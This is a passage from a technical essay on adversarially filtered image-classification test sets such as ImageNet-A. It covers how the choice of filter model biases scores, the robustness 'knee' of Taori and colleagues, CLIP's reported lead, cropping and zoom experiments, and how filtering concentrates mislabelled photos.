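Later work disputes that background is the main cause of the drops. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) reports that, for some large CLIP models, isolating the animal from its background left the gap almost unchanged. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes many of the errors to differences in viewpoint and size, and to confusion between similar species. The effect of swapping the filter doesn't depend on which explanation is right, because selecting groups by a model's accuracy captures anything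 that makes one group harder for that model.

### Possible remedies

The easiest remedy is to leave the filter model out of the results. Phang and colleagues recommend not using a filter model's own score to measure how hard a test is. But this doesn't correct the scores of models related to the filter. If Wang and colleagues had left out only the ResNet-50, their second selection would still have been harder than their first for every other ImageNet-trained model they tested.

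Another option is to filter with several very different models, which Phang and colleagues suggest might spread the disadvantage more evenly. The result depends on how the filters are combined. One rule keeps an example only if all the filter models get it wrong. This removes examples that only one model gets wrong, but every filter model then scores zero on the resulting test set. ImageNet-A's filter used this rule, but with two very similar networks.

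A more lenient rule keeps an example if at least one filter model gets it wrong. Write $E_m$ for the set of examples in the pool that filter model $m$ gets wrong, and $U$ for all the examples that at least one of them gets wrong. Filter model $m$ then scores

$$1 - \frac{|E_m|}{|U|}$$

The lenient rule keeps every photo that a filter model gets wrong, so the filter models keep the ranking they had on the whole pool. In the earlier example with 1,000 photos, the filter model $f$ and the unrelated model each make 100 errors, and they share 60 of them. Filtering with both models leaves 140 photos, and each model scores 29%. The sibling of $f$ also makes 100 errors on the whole pool, but up to 15 of them may be on photos that both filter models got right, which the rule removes. Its score could therefore be anywhere from 29% to 39%, so the rule can favour models that took no part in the filtering.

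Baldini, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Keeping Up with the Language Models*, used this rule to make a test of social bias harder. They generated new sentences and kept those that at least one of three language models got wrong. They left a fourth model, ALBERT, out of the filtering. The four models had averaged about 95% on the old test. On the new one, ALBERT scored 68.9%, two of the filter models scored between 60% and about 69%, and the third filter model, ELECTRA, scored 33.8%.

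The sentences were thus hard for a model that hadn't helped choose them. ALBERT had the highest score, but its lead over the next model was small and could come from errors that the filter removed. ELECTRA had also been the weakest on the old test, so its low score is probably due more to a large number of errors in the pool than to an unfair filter. These calculations are approximate because Baldini and colleagues removed some sentences by hand and added others after filtering.

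Using several filters takes more computation, and Phang and colleagues point out that it wouldn't stop AFLite from favouring questions whose labels people disagree about. Adding filters also helps only if they differ enough from one another. Judging by CounterAnimal, a ResNet and a vision transformer trained on the same photos may be too similar, and a better set of filters would include models trained on different data.

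The most informative remedy is to filter the same pool separately with different models and publish every model's score on each version, as Wang and colleagues did. If one model beats another with every filter, the filter can't be the reason. If the order reverses, as it did for some CLIP and ImageNet models, neither test alone is enough to tell which model is more robust. For ImageNet-A, this would require the original candidate pool, because running another filter on the 7,500 released photos could only remove more of them, not restore those that the ResNet-50s classified correctly.

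## How scores on filtered and unfiltered test sets rise as models improve

Comparing models of different strengths also shows what a filter does. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) plotted the scores of 204 models on ImageNet-A and several unfiltered sets against the models' ordinary ImageNet accuracy. Scores on the unfiltered sets rose steadily with ordinary accuracy, while scores on ImageNet-A stayed close to zero until ordinary accuracy reached that of a ResNet-50, then climbed steeply.

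### Accuracy beyond what ImageNet predicts

A model can do better on shifted photos simply because it is a better classifier. In an example from Taori and colleagues, one model falls from 80% on the standard test to 75% on the shifted one, and another falls from 90% to 76%. The second model has the higher shifted score, but it loses 14 points, compared with five for the first.

They therefore compare each model with what is normal for its ordinary accuracy. Write $\mathrm{acc}_1(f)$ for the accuracy of model $f$ on the standard test and $\mathrm{acc}_2(f)$ for its accuracy on the shifted one. Let $\beta(x)$ be the shifted accuracy one would expect from a model with standard accuracy $x$. Effective robustness is then

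$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

To find $\beta$, Taori and colleagues used only the 78 "standard" models in their collection, which had trained on ImageNet-1K without any special method for robustness. They converted all accuracies to the logit scale and fitted a straight line there:

$$\mathrm{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \mathrm{logit}\,\beta(x) = a + b\,\mathrm{logit}(x)$$

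The logit scale stretches the region near 100%, where each further point is harder to gain. A rise from 90 to 95% counts for as much as a rise from 50 to 68%.

A method can raise effective robustness, $\rho$, and still be useless if it lowers ordinary accuracy a lot and shifted accuracy slightly less. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy that the method produces in a given model. On a set of video frames, models trained on pixel-level adversarial examples had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but the ResNet-50s among them were on average 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than an ordinary ResNet-50.

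### A nearly straight line on unfiltered photos

The 204 models ranged from AlexNet to EfficientNets and included no vision transformers. Of these, 86 used some method meant to improve robustness, and 30 were trained on much more data than ImageNet-1K.

The line accounts for almost all of the variation between models on ImageNetV2 ($r^2 = 1.00$) and 95% of it on ObjectNet ($r^2 = 0.95$). Ordinary accuracy is therefore nearly enough to predict how an ImageNet-trained model will do on either set, and knowing the model's design adds very little. On ImageNetV2, for example, the standard ResNet-50 was 0.8 points below the line and DenseNet-121 was 0.1 points above it.

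The gap also shrinks slowly as models improve. The line predicts that a model with 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet will get about 64% on ImageNetV2, a gap of 12 points. At 88.3%, the predicted gap is 8.6 points. EfficientNet-L2, which used 300 million extra photos from Google, scored 88.3% with a gap of 7.5 points, so its effective robustness was 1.1 points. Among models more accurate than a ResNet-50, the highest effective robustness was 2.1 points, for a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes. Extra data didn't always help. A ResNet-101 that also trained on Google's 300 million photos was 0.2 points below the line.

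Taori and colleagues tested the effect of the amount of training data by cutting the number of photos per class by factors of up to 32 and, in other runs, cutting the number of classes. Accuracy fell on both tests, but the models stayed on the same line.

### The knee on ImageNet-A

Taori and colleagues plotted models' accuracy on ImageNet-A against a standard score, their accuracy on the ordinary ImageNet photos of the same 200 classes. The plot bends sharply at the standard score of a ResNet-50, and they call this bend a knee. Models below that score get close to the 0.5% expected from guessing on ImageNet-A. Above it, each additional point on the ordinary photos comes with at least eight points on ImageNet-A. Because a single line can't fit both patterns, they fitted one on each side of the knee.

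Methods meant to improve robustness made little difference to a ResNet-50's results. Taori and colleagues attribute most of the knee in the curve to the filter and conclude that adversarial filtering doesn't necessarily produce a harder distribution shift. Accuracy initially drops by a very large amount, but later models regain it quickly, much as BERT did on SWAG. On the unfiltered sets, the drop is smaller but lasts longer.

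The steep slope also makes effective robustness less reliable on ImageNet-A. For a model with about 90% accuracy on ImageNet's 10,000 validation photos of the 200 classes, sampling error is around 0.6 points either way at 95% confidence. A slope of eight turns that into an error of almost five points in the expected ImageNet-A score.

### A single order of difficulty

A very simple model of photo difficulty produces the same knee. Suppose the photos in the candidate pool can be ordered from easiest to hardest, and every classifier gets the photos right up to some point in the order and wrong after it. If the filter model gets the easiest 90% right, the filtered set contains the hardest 10%. A classifier that gets the easiest 92% of the pool right gets 2 of those 10 percentage points, so it scores 20% on the filtered set.

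With $a$ for the filter model's accuracy on the pool and $x$ for another model's, the score on the survivors is

$$S(x) = \max\left(0, \frac{x - a}{1 - a}\right)$$

| Accuracy on the whole pool | Score on the survivors | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 0% | 85 |
| 90% (the filter model) | 0% | 90 |
| 92% | 20% | 72 |
| 95% | 50% | 45 |
| 98% | 80% | 18 |

A model that scores 90% or less on the unfiltered pool scores zero on the filtered set. Above 90%, each additional point on the pool adds ten points on the filtered set. These scores equal the minimum derived earlier for a better model, because here a better model gets wrong only examples that weaker models also get wrong.

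The slope depends only on the fraction of the pool that the filter keeps. If the filter keeps 1%, a one-point gain on the unfiltered pool corresponds to a 100-point gain on the filtered set. Filtering with ResNet-50s kept 11% of the dragonfly images that Hendrycks and colleagues downloaded, which would give a slope of about nine.

The real filter gave each photo twenty chances to be classified correctly, so it behaved like a classifier somewhat better than a single ResNet-50 given one try. Under the simple model, scores on the filtered set should therefore start to rise at an accuracy slightly above an ordinary ResNet-50's. This seems to be the case, since a ResNet-101 still scores only 2.7%.

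A low starting score isn't enough to explain why scores on a filtered set recover so quickly. Suppose a model with 90% ordinary accuracy scores 2% on a very hard unfiltered set, and that scores on this set follow a line with a slope of one on the logit scale, roughly the slope for ImageNetV2. A model with 98% ordinary accuracy would then score 10%, compared with 80% in the simple model of filtering. An unfiltered set could in principle have a steeper line, however.

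### Where the simple model goes wrong

Classifiers differ in which photos they find hard, so two with the same accuracy on the unfiltered pool can score differently on the photos left after filtering. In the comparison by Bai and colleagues, DeiT-small scored almost four times as high on ImageNet-A as a ResNet-50 with nearly the same ImageNet accuracy.

Models with the same design can score very differently. In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper compared 48 ResNet-50s that differed only in how they were trained, none of them with outside data. Two that were trained with modern recipes scored 10.4 points apart on ImageNet-A. Some of that gap may come from differences in ordinary accuracy, but ResNet-50, the design used for the filtering, clearly doesn't always score at the bottom.

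The simple model also leaves out chance. It predicts that a retrained ResNet-50 would score zero like the original, but when retrained, the network actually got about 2% right. A more lenient filter would have kept more near misses, and the bend would probably have been more gradual.

The simple model's most important failure is that its horizontal axis shows accuracy on the candidate pool. Taori and colleagues had to use accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photos, which come from other sources. A model can improve a lot on photos like those in the pool and hardly at all on ImageNet, as ConvNeXt-B seems to have done with extra pretraining. So the close match between the predicted slope of nine or ten and the measured slope of at least eight is partly luck.

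The slope also depends on which classes are used to measure standard accuracy. Ordinary classifiers already get 90% or more of the standard photos of the 200 classes right, so their accuracy there can rise by at most ten points. The slope is gentler when standard accuracy is measured on all 1,000 classes. Bai and colleagues found that going from a ResNet-50 to a ResNet-200 raised standard accuracy from 76.9 to 82.1% and the ImageNet-A score from 3.2 to 23.8%, or about four points on ImageNet-A for each point of standard accuracy. That is still far steeper than on ImageNetV2, where the fitted line rises by about 1.3 points for each point of standard accuracy between 76 and 88%.

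### People select unfiltered photos too

Nobody used a classifier's mistakes to choose the photos in ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet, but neither set is a random sample of all possible photos.

Photos were chosen for ImageNetV2 based on their selection frequency, the share of Mechanical Turk workers who picked a photo as an example of its class. The set has three versions, which differ in how high a frequency they require. The version most researchers use is designed to match the frequencies in the original ImageNet test set.

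Matching on votes can go wrong because a handful of votes is a noisy measure. For example, each worker might have a 90% chance of picking a clear photo and a 60% chance of picking an ambiguous one, and both test sets might keep only photos that exactly eight out of ten workers picked. If the original source has three clear photos for every ambiguous one, 83% of the photos kept from it will be clear. If the new source has equal numbers of each, only 62% will be clear, so the new set will be harder even though every photo in both sets got eight votes.

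Engstrom and colleagues (2020) studied this bias and, according to Hendrycks and colleagues, estimated the true drop in accuracy from ImageNet to ImageNetV2 at less than 3.6%, compared with the 11 to 14 points that Recht and colleagues had measured. If so, most of the measured drop would come from having kept slightly harder photos. The straight line still describes how models compare, but its distance below equal accuracy on the two test sets reflects the new source of photos less than it seemed to.

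ObjectNet is further from everyday photography. People staged the pictures, placing household objects in unusual positions and rooms and photographing them from set viewpoints. Only 113 of its classes overlap with ImageNet's. A classifier's score on it depends on how many chairs the designers wanted lying on their side, regardless of how often chairs lie that way in people's homes. Taori and colleagues mention that Borji found possible problems with ObjectNet's labels, though a substantial drop in accuracy remained after allowing for them.

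Still, unlike selecting images by a network's errors, selecting them by workers' votes or by a design fixed in advance doesn't force any classifier's score to zero, and there is no particular reason for it to favour one architecture family over another. Votes could favour models whose mistakes resemble people's, but the errors of people and ImageNet-trained networks overlap only slightly.

### CLIP and the ResNet-101

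The difference between filtered and unfiltered test sets affects one of the best-known claims about robustness. In *CLIP*, its announcement of the model, OpenAI said that CLIP closes the "robustness gap" between ImageNet and shifted test sets by up to 75%. OpenAI tested CLIP "zero-shot", giving it only the names of the classes and no training on ImageNet's labelled photos. It illustrated the claim by comparing its best CLIP model with a ResNet-101 that had the same accuracy on ImageNet.

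| Test set | Chosen using a model's errors? | ResNet-101 | Zero-shot CLIP | CLIP's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | no | 76.2% | 76.2% | 0 |
| ImageNetV2 | no | 64.3% | 70.1% | 5.8 |
| ImageNet Sketch | no | 25.2% | 60.2% | 35.0 |
| ObjectNet | no | 32.6% | 72.3% | 39.7 |
| ImageNet-R | no | 37.7% | 88.9% | 51.2 |
| ImageNet-A | yes | 2.7% | 77.1% | 74.4 |

CLIP's 74-point lead over ResNet-101 on ImageNet-A is the most striking result, and also the one that depends most on the comparison model. ResNet-101 is closely related to the model used for filtering, and its ImageNet accuracy is just at the point where ImageNet-A scores begin to rise sharply. Bai and colleagues' DeiT-small had roughly the same ImageNet accuracy, 76.8%, and scored 12.2% on ImageNet-A. Against that model, CLIP's lead would be 65 points. The CLIP model also took inputs of 336 by 336 pixels, and larger inputs help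 more on ImageNet-A than on most test sets. But no plausible correction for the filter or input size would eliminate CLIP's lead.

CLIP's leads on the unfiltered sets confirm that its advantage is real. Its 5.8-point lead over ResNet-101 on ImageNetV2 is large for that set, though much smaller than its 74-point lead on ImageNet-A. ResNet-101 lies almost exactly on the line of Taori and colleagues, so 5.8 points is close to CLIP's effective robustness on ImageNetV2. None of the more accurate models in their collection had more than 2.1. CLIP roughly halved the ImageNetV2 gap, from 11.9 points to 6.1, after years in which better classifiers had done little to close it. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) also found that CLIP models had the best effective robustness on all seven natural shifts it tested, but no advantage on ImageNet-C's artificial corruptions.

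Averaging the filtered set with the others changes some conclusions and leaves others alone. Over the five shifted sets in the table, the ResNet-101 averages 32.5% and CLIP 73.7%, a lead of 41 points. Without ImageNet-A the averages are 40.0% and 72.9%, and the lead is 33. One set out of five thus supplies 36% of the total lead. The share of the gap that CLIP closes hardly moves, though. Measured from the 76.2% that both models reach on ImageNet, it is 94% with ImageNet-A and 91% without. (OpenAI's own figure of 75% comes from seven sets and a different baseline.)

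Including a filtered set more easily changes claims that depend on a threshold. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) measures robustness partly by the share of its ImageNet accuracy that a model keeps on five shifted sets, and reports that models trained on ImageNet typically keep less than half. The ResNet-101 keeps 43% over the five shifted sets in the table but 52% over the four unfiltered ones, so it loses more than half only when the filtered set is included. Gavrikov and Keuper average results on ImageNet-A and two sets of artificially corrupted photos into one robustness score. Their main models are all ResNet-50s, so they avoid comparing architecture families on this score, but a nine-point gain on ImageNet-A alone would still raise it by three points.

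CLIP is also a good test of the knee, because one can raise its ImageNet accuracy without changing how it processes images. OpenAI did this by fitting a simple classifier to CLIP's features using ImageNet's labelled photos, which raised ImageNet accuracy by 9.2 points, to 85.4%. The ImageNet-A score fell by 1.9 points, although the trend to the right of the knee implies a large rise. Scores also fell on ObjectNet, ImageNet-R and the sketches, but rose by 5.8 points on ImageNetV2, whose photos are most like ImageNet's. The steep slope therefore describes how ImageNet-trained models have tended to improve, and a change that adds a point on ImageNet won't necessarily add eight on ImageNet-A.

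CLIP's robustness seems to depend more on its training data than on learning from captions. According to *Interpreting CLIP*, CLIP models trained only on captioned ImageNet photos have no effective robustness.

### Rankings at the bottom of the scale

Researchers still use ImageNet-A on models to the left of the knee, where its scores barely distinguish them. Zhang, Hulkund and colleagues presented a method in *Mind the Tail* (October 2026) for choosing which photos to train on when only some can be used. It favours photos with rare visual features, such as a hand holding a bird, as long as similar photos exist elsewhere in the data. They used it to pick 10, 30 or 50% of ImageNet-1K, trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on each selection and compared the results with those of other selection methods, including CCS, which samples photos across a range of difficulty, and EL2N, which favours photos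 on which a network makes large errors.

| Selection method | ImageNet (10 / 30 / 50%) | ImageNetV2 (10 / 30 / 50%) | ImageNet-A (10 / 30 / 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 48.6 / 64.2 / 67.2 | 36.3 / 49.3 / 50.9 | 1.4 / 1.2 / 1.1 |
| EL2N | 11.2 / 45.4 / 64.1 | 13.4 / 23.4 / 45.2 | 1.2 / 1.0 / 1.1 |
| CCS | 50.1 / 64.8 / 68.4 | 37.4 / 49.1 / 51.2 | 1.3 / 1.6 / 1.4 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 49.2 / 65.2 / 67.7 | 37.2 / 50.1 / 50.7 | 1.7 / 2.0 / 1.5 |

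The new method performs best on ImageNet-A at every rate, but on ImageNetV2 it does so only at 30%. At 50% on ImageNetV2, it does worse than both CCS and random selection. Zhang and colleagues interpret the pattern across their tests as a sign that covering rare features helps most when the distribution shift is large.

The ImageNet-A column gives that reading little support. ImageNet-A has 7,500 photos, so the method's lead over the next best is about 23 photos at 10%, 30 at 30% and eight at 50%. Sampling error on a score of 1.5% is nearly 0.3 points either way, or about 20 photos, which is about as large as most of these leads. Retraining the network would add more variation. Results on ImageNet-R, which has no ResNet filter, are better evidence. The method led there by 0.4 points at 10% and 1.3 at 30%, and tied with random selection at 50%.

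In the same table, ImageNet-A scores barely change before the knee of the curve. With random selection, increasing the share of training photos from 10 to 50% added 18.6 percentage points on ImageNet and 14.6 on ImageNetV2, while the ImageNet-A score fell from 1.4 to 1.1%. The EL2N network trained on 10% of the photos classified 11.2% of ordinary ImageNet photos correctly and scored 1.2% on ImageNet-A, slightly more than a network with 67.2% ordinary accuracy. ImageNet-A is therefore a poor test for ranking these classifiers.

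### Finding failures and counting them

Taori and colleagues conclude that filtering need not make a shift harder. They are right about ImageNet-A compared with ImageNetV2 if a harder shift means one whose gap persists as models improve. But the gap itself was still larger on ImageNet-A for CLIP. CLIP scored 77.1% on ImageNet-A and 70.1% on ImageNetV2, but ImageNet-A has only 200 classes, which were chosen to be easy to tell apart. If CLIP gets at least 90% of ordinary photos of those classes right, its gap is at least 12.9 points on ImageNet-A, compared with six on ImageNetV2.

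Supporters of filtering can fairly say that a random sample is a poor way to look for rare failures. Suppose two classifiers get 98% and 99% of a pool right. On 500 random photos, their scores would differ by about five photos, which could easily be chance. In the simple model with one order of difficulty, they would score 80% and 90% on the filtered photos, a difference of 50 photos out of 500. People have to check and label every test photo, so needing fewer photos to detect a difference saves a great deal of work. Filtering also gives researchers many actual failures to examine, whereas a random sample of the same size would contain only a few.

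A filtered set is good evidence that such failures exist and that other models share them. The evidence was very strong for the classifiers of 2019, when networks that had no part in the filtering failed on 97 or 98% of the photos. It is now weaker for image classifiers in general, because CLIP gets 77% of the photos right, so at most 23% can be weaknesses that it shares with the ResNet-50s. The shared failures were mainly those of models trained on ImageNet-1K, which supports the point made by Taori and colleagues that filtering can produce sets that are hard only for a particular class of existing models.

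A model's ImageNet-A score doesn't show how often it fails on photos from the websites the set was drawn from. A ResNet-50 that gets 2% of ImageNet-A right might fail on one in ten of those photos or on one in three. An improvement from 2% to 77% doesn't show that errors on photos from those websites fell by three quarters either, since the set leaves out any new errors on photos that the ResNet-50s got right. ImageNetV2 does give a failure rate, but only for photos collected from Flickr by ImageNet's procedure and screened with the same kind of vote. That rate is 36% for a ResNet-101 and 30% for CLIP. The improvement is much smaller than on ImageNet-A, and these rates are more useful for deciding whether to rely on a classifier for photos of that sort.

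## What makes the surviving photos hard

A network can misclassify a photo because it doesn't recognise the object, because the object is badly framed, or because the label is wrong. The filter keeps all of these photos. But a wrong label isn't a fault in the network, and a closer crop may be enough for the network to recognise a badly framed object.

### Failure modes seen by eye

Hendrycks and colleagues looked through tens of thousands of candidate photos and described the recurring mistakes. Networks applied some labels too broadly, predicting "tricycle" for bicycles and even circles, "digital clock" for keyboards and calculators, and "harvestman" (a long-legged relative of spiders) for thin lines spreading from a point. The networks relied heavily on colour and texture. They also seemed to base predictions on the usual background of an object, such as "hummingbird" for a feeder, "shovel"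 for snow or "garbage truck" for a dumpster. Across several frames of a swimming alligator, the predictions changed between unrelated classes, including a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel.

These observations don't come from a controlled test. The team looked at photos that the filter networks had misclassified, so they couldn't tell how often snow or a feeder appeared in photos that the networks classified correctly. Showing that snow causes the answer "shovel" would require removing the snow and keeping everything else the same. The team did something similar with one photo, which a network had confidently classified as a banana. When they changed the colours, the network classified it correctly.

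The alligator frames suggest a different problem. The model's answer keeps changing from one frame to the next, although the animal and the water presumably change little, so a fixed link between water and some other class can't explain the changes.

### Training on the survivors

Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on 80% of ImageNet-A, or about 30 photos per class, and it still classified fewer than 2% of the remaining photos correctly. The correct class was among its top five answers for fewer than 5%. Guessing among the 200 classes would give 0.5% and 2.5%. If the surviving photos had a few simple traits in common, the network should have been able to learn them and do better.

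The photos therefore probably cause errors for many different reasons, so that learning to avoid one mistake doesn't help with others. The cap of 15 photos per confusion made this more likely, because it left few examples of any one mistake to learn from. Thirty photos per class is also few for learning a new way to recognise something. Training also can't recover the details of a small object if they were lost when the photo was shrunk to the network's input size.

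### Background and object size

Li and colleagues suspected that the backgrounds made these photos hard. They ran a ResNeXt-50 on 100 random photos from ImageNet-A and used Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the parts of an image that contributed most to the network's answer. In about 70% of the photos the network got wrong, they judged by eye that the highlighted area did not overlap with the object at all.

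Cropping is a more direct test. Ten volunteers drew a box around the object in each photo, and Li and colleagues ran several networks on the contents of the boxes. A ResNeXt-50 rose from 4.8% on the full photos to 29.4% on the crops, and the best network they tried rose from 44.7% to 59.6%. ResNet-50 rose from 0% to 25.2%, but this alone would be weak evidence, because the filter had fixed its score at zero and any change to the photos could only raise it. The ResNeXt-50 was not used in the filtering, and it gained almost as much.

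Cropping removes the background, but it also enlarges the object. To separate the two effects, Li and colleagues gave the ResNet-50 each crop at roughly the size the object had in the full photo, then at double that size. At the original size, the model scored 16.9%, so removing the background accounted for about two thirds of its gain from cropping and enlarging the object for the rest.

| Longer side of the object, as a share of the frame | Photos | Crop at original size | Crop at twice the size |
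|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1/2 | 2,140 | 11.9% | 13.8% |
| 1/4 to 1/2 | 2,213 | 23.8% | 31.0% |
| 1/8 to 1/4 | 2,034 | 19.7% | 37.6% |
| 1/16 to 1/8 | 868 | 7.6% | 27.5% |
| Up to 1/16 | 118 | 0.9% | 6.8% |

Enlarging helped most when the object was small. But in 29% of the photos the object already spanned more than half the frame, and the ResNet-50 still got 88% of these wrong after cropping. Doubling their size raised accuracy by only two points. Bad framing can't explain these failures, so the cause must be the object's appearance, something covering it, or the label.

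A person had to locate the objects for the networks in this experiment, but Li and colleagues also tested object detectors, which find and name objects without that help. With the same input size, a ResNeXt-101 scored 7.4% as an ordinary classifier and 22.3% as part of a detector. The detector had an advantage because it was trained on photos in which people had marked the objects' positions.

Wang and colleagues only conjectured that small objects explained why larger inputs helped their networks. Guo later tested the filter's effect on object size by applying the ImageNet-A rule to ImageNet's own validation photos of the 200 classes. In the correctly labelled photos that survived, the object covered a median of 21% of the image, compared with 44% in all the photos. Both figures come from the same pool, so the filter itself favours small objects, apart from any effect of using photos from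 iNaturalist and Flickr.

### The best of 324 zooms

In *ImageNet-Hard*, Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) asked how much a better crop could reduce the difficulty of several test sets. They resized each photo to 36 scales and cropped a square at nine positions in each, giving 324 versions. They counted a photo as correctly classified if the network got at least one version right.

| Model | ImageNet-A, standard crop | ImageNet-A, best of 324 | ObjectNet, standard crop | ObjectNet, best of 324 |
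|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.8% | 42.2% | 14.2% | 59.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.2% | 66.7% | 36.2% | 76.8% |
| ViT-B/32 | 9.6% | 78.0% | 30.9% | 79.3% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 71.3% | 98.5% | 66.3% | 93.1% |

The scores for the best zoom are upper bounds, because one needs to know the right answer to pick the crop that produces it. In ordinary use, a network would give many different answers to the 324 crops and nobody would know which to trust. Luck also plays a part. With $K$ classes, 324 independent guesses include the right one with probability

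$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right)^{324}$$

which is 80% for ImageNet-A's 200 classes and 94% for the 113 ObjectNet classes that are also in ImageNet. Real networks have fewer chances than this, because they tend to repeat their answer on similar crops. So the ResNet-50's 66.7% doesn't mean that it is worse than guessing, but it doesn't mean that the network can recognise two thirds of the objects either.

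A single fixed zoom gives a fairer estimate. When Taesiri and colleagues enlarged every ImageNet-A photo and kept only the centre, the ResNet-50's accuracy rose from almost zero to 14.6%. ViT-B/32, which wasn't used in the filtering, rose from 9.6% to 24.7%. Zooming in on the centre helps because the objects tend to be there. Even with the best choice of scale, the ResNet-50 did about 25 points worse when the zoom was aimed at the least useful position than at the centre. The difference was 23 points on ObjectNet but only one to five on the other sets. ObjectNet was built without filtering by a model, so small, centred objects aren't unique to filtered sets. Some progress on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet may come from better zooming rather than from recognising objects in unusual forms or positions.

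CLIP got all but about 116 of the ImageNet-A photos right with at least one crop. Taesiri and colleagues built a new test set, ImageNet-Hard, from such failures. They ran CLIP ViT-L/14 on seven existing sets, including ImageNet, ImageNet-A, ObjectNet and a set of sketches, and kept the 13,925 images that it got wrong in all 324 versions. They removed 295 that made no sense, such as an entirely black picture labeled "great white shark". Two groups of students then checked 3,133 images flagged as doubtful, and the 2,280 that didn't pass were removed. Dropping 370 more from overlapping classes such as "tub" and "bathtub" left 10,980 images.

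As with ImageNet-A, the model used for filtering and its relatives scored lowest. That CLIP model scored 1.9%, and its close relative with 336-pixel inputs scored 2.0%. AlexNet, a far weaker network than either, scored 7.3%. The best classifier tested, a very large EfficientNet with 800-pixel inputs, scored 39.0%.

### Failure types shared by 2,200 models

The studies of cropping show that framing matters but don't compare it with other causes. Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023), in *ImageNet-X*, did so for ImageNet's 50,000 validation photos. Trained annotators compared each photo with three typical ones from its class and ticked what was different from a list of 16 factors, such as pose, background, lighting and size. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues then chose the most important factor for each photo, using the annotator's written description, and tested more than 2,200 models.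 They measured how much each factor raised a model's error rate:

$$\text{error ratio} = \frac{1 - \text{accuracy on photos with the factor}}{1 - \text{accuracy on all photos}}$$

The ratios were similar for convolutional networks and transformers, and for models with and without extra training data. Models had the most trouble with unusual textures, unusual types within a class (such as a rare breed), and objects partly hidden behind others. Pose and background were among the factors that caused the least trouble. These shared weaknesses help explain why photos that fool a ResNet-50 often fool other designs.

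The result for background seems to contradict Li and colleagues because the two studies looked at different things. The annotators marked the background as different in about 80% of the photos, but a different background doesn't necessarily suggest a wrong answer. ImageNet-A contains only photos that networks misclassified, so misleading backgrounds should be more common there.

Youbi Idrissi and colleagues also checked how accurate ImageNet's labels were for each factor. The labels were least accurate on the same factors where the best models did worst. So some errors that seem to come from texture or rare breeds may come from wrong labels.

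### Why filtering concentrates wrong labels

A model is almost certain to be marked wrong on a photo with a wrong label, however good it is. Suppose 30 of 1,000 candidate photos have wrong labels and the filter model gets 90% of the other 970 right. It makes 97 real errors, so 127 photos survive, and 24% of them have wrong labels. If the filter model gets 97% right, it makes only 29 real errors. Then 51% of the survivors have wrong labels, though nobody has changed a label. In general, with $\pi$ for the share of wrong labels in the pool and $a$ for the model's accuracy on the rest, the share among the survivors is

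$$\theta = \frac{\pi}{\pi + (1 - \pi)(1 - a)}$$

Better filter models therefore produce test sets with more wrong labels, unless people check the photos afterwards.

Guo measured this effect on ImageNet's validation photos, which people have relabelled twice. According to the more recent relabelling, ReImageNet, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong, meaning that the labelled class isn't in the photo. A ResNet-50 misclassified about a quarter of the photos, and 28% of those had wrong labels. The formula gives about 40%, which is too high because it assumes that the filter keeps every photo with a wrong label. Guo's figures imply that the ResNet-50 agreed with about four in ten of the wrong labels, perhaps because it had learned from training labels with similar mistakes.

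Filtering with 66 classifiers left 1,892 photos whose labels none of the models predicted. Of the photos that relabelling could settle, 61% had wrong labels, and another 26% had a correct label but showed several labelled objects. Only 11% were the kind that builders of hard test sets want, correctly labelled photos of one object that none of the models could identify.

This is hard to reconcile with Meding and colleagues' finding that wrong labels explained only a small part of the errors that networks share. Their set of "impossible" photos was about three times as large, which should lower the share of wrong labels, but by Guo's figures the share would still be around 40%. The two studies therefore probably also differ in what they count as a wrong label.

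### A curve for predicting wrong labels

Guo tried 482 filters on the validation photos, varying the number of models and the number of crops. Apart from those that used zooming, they followed roughly one curve. With $f$ for the share of photos that survive,

$$\theta \approx 1.3\,\pi f^{-0.47}$$

Each time a stricter filter halves the number of surviving photos, the share with wrong labels rises by a factor of about 1.4. Zooming raised that share more slowly, because a network with 324 chances also matches many wrong labels.

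Guo fitted the curve to models trained on ImageNet's labels, with slightly different numbers for each type of filter. For filters built from CLIP-like models, the curve's predictions of the share of wrong labels were off by an average of 2.4 percentage points, and they were as accurate for models with very large pretraining sets. Both tests used new models but the same photos. On ImageNetV2, the curve predicted that 46% of the photos that all 66 classifiers got wrong would have wrong labels, but 67% did. A builder with a new pool of photos can expect the share to rise, but it is safer to check a sample than to rely on the curve to predict how much.

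The curve's prediction is much too high for ImageNet-A's rule, which kept only 2.3% of the validation photos of the 200 classes. For a filter this strict, the curve predicts that 60.4% of the labels will be wrong, but Guo found that 24.1% were.

The curve predicts too high a share of wrong labels for ImageNet-A because the networks there can choose among only 200 classes. With all 1,000 classes available, the same rule kept 6.9% of the photos, and 28% of those had wrong labels, within four points of the prediction. When the choice is limited to 200 classes, the network's answer matches the label on every photo it had confused only with one of the other 800, so the filter removes those photos. These confusions are about as common for correct labels as for wrong ones. The number of survivors therefore falls by two thirds, which raises the curve's prediction, while the actual share of wrong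 labels hardly changes.

The 15% limit on the network's confidence in the labelled class did not change the share of wrong labels either. Removing the limit raised the number of surviving photos from 223 to 327, but 24% were wrongly labelled with or without it.

A stronger filter model would have left a larger share of mislabeled photos. When Guo repeated the ten-crop rule with AlexNet, 14% of the surviving photos had wrong labels. With BEiTv2-L, one of the strongest models in the study, 57% did, although only 58 photos survived. In this respect ImageNet-A benefited from its modest filter model, and repeating the procedure with a current model would produce a much worse shortlist.

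### What the hand review achieved

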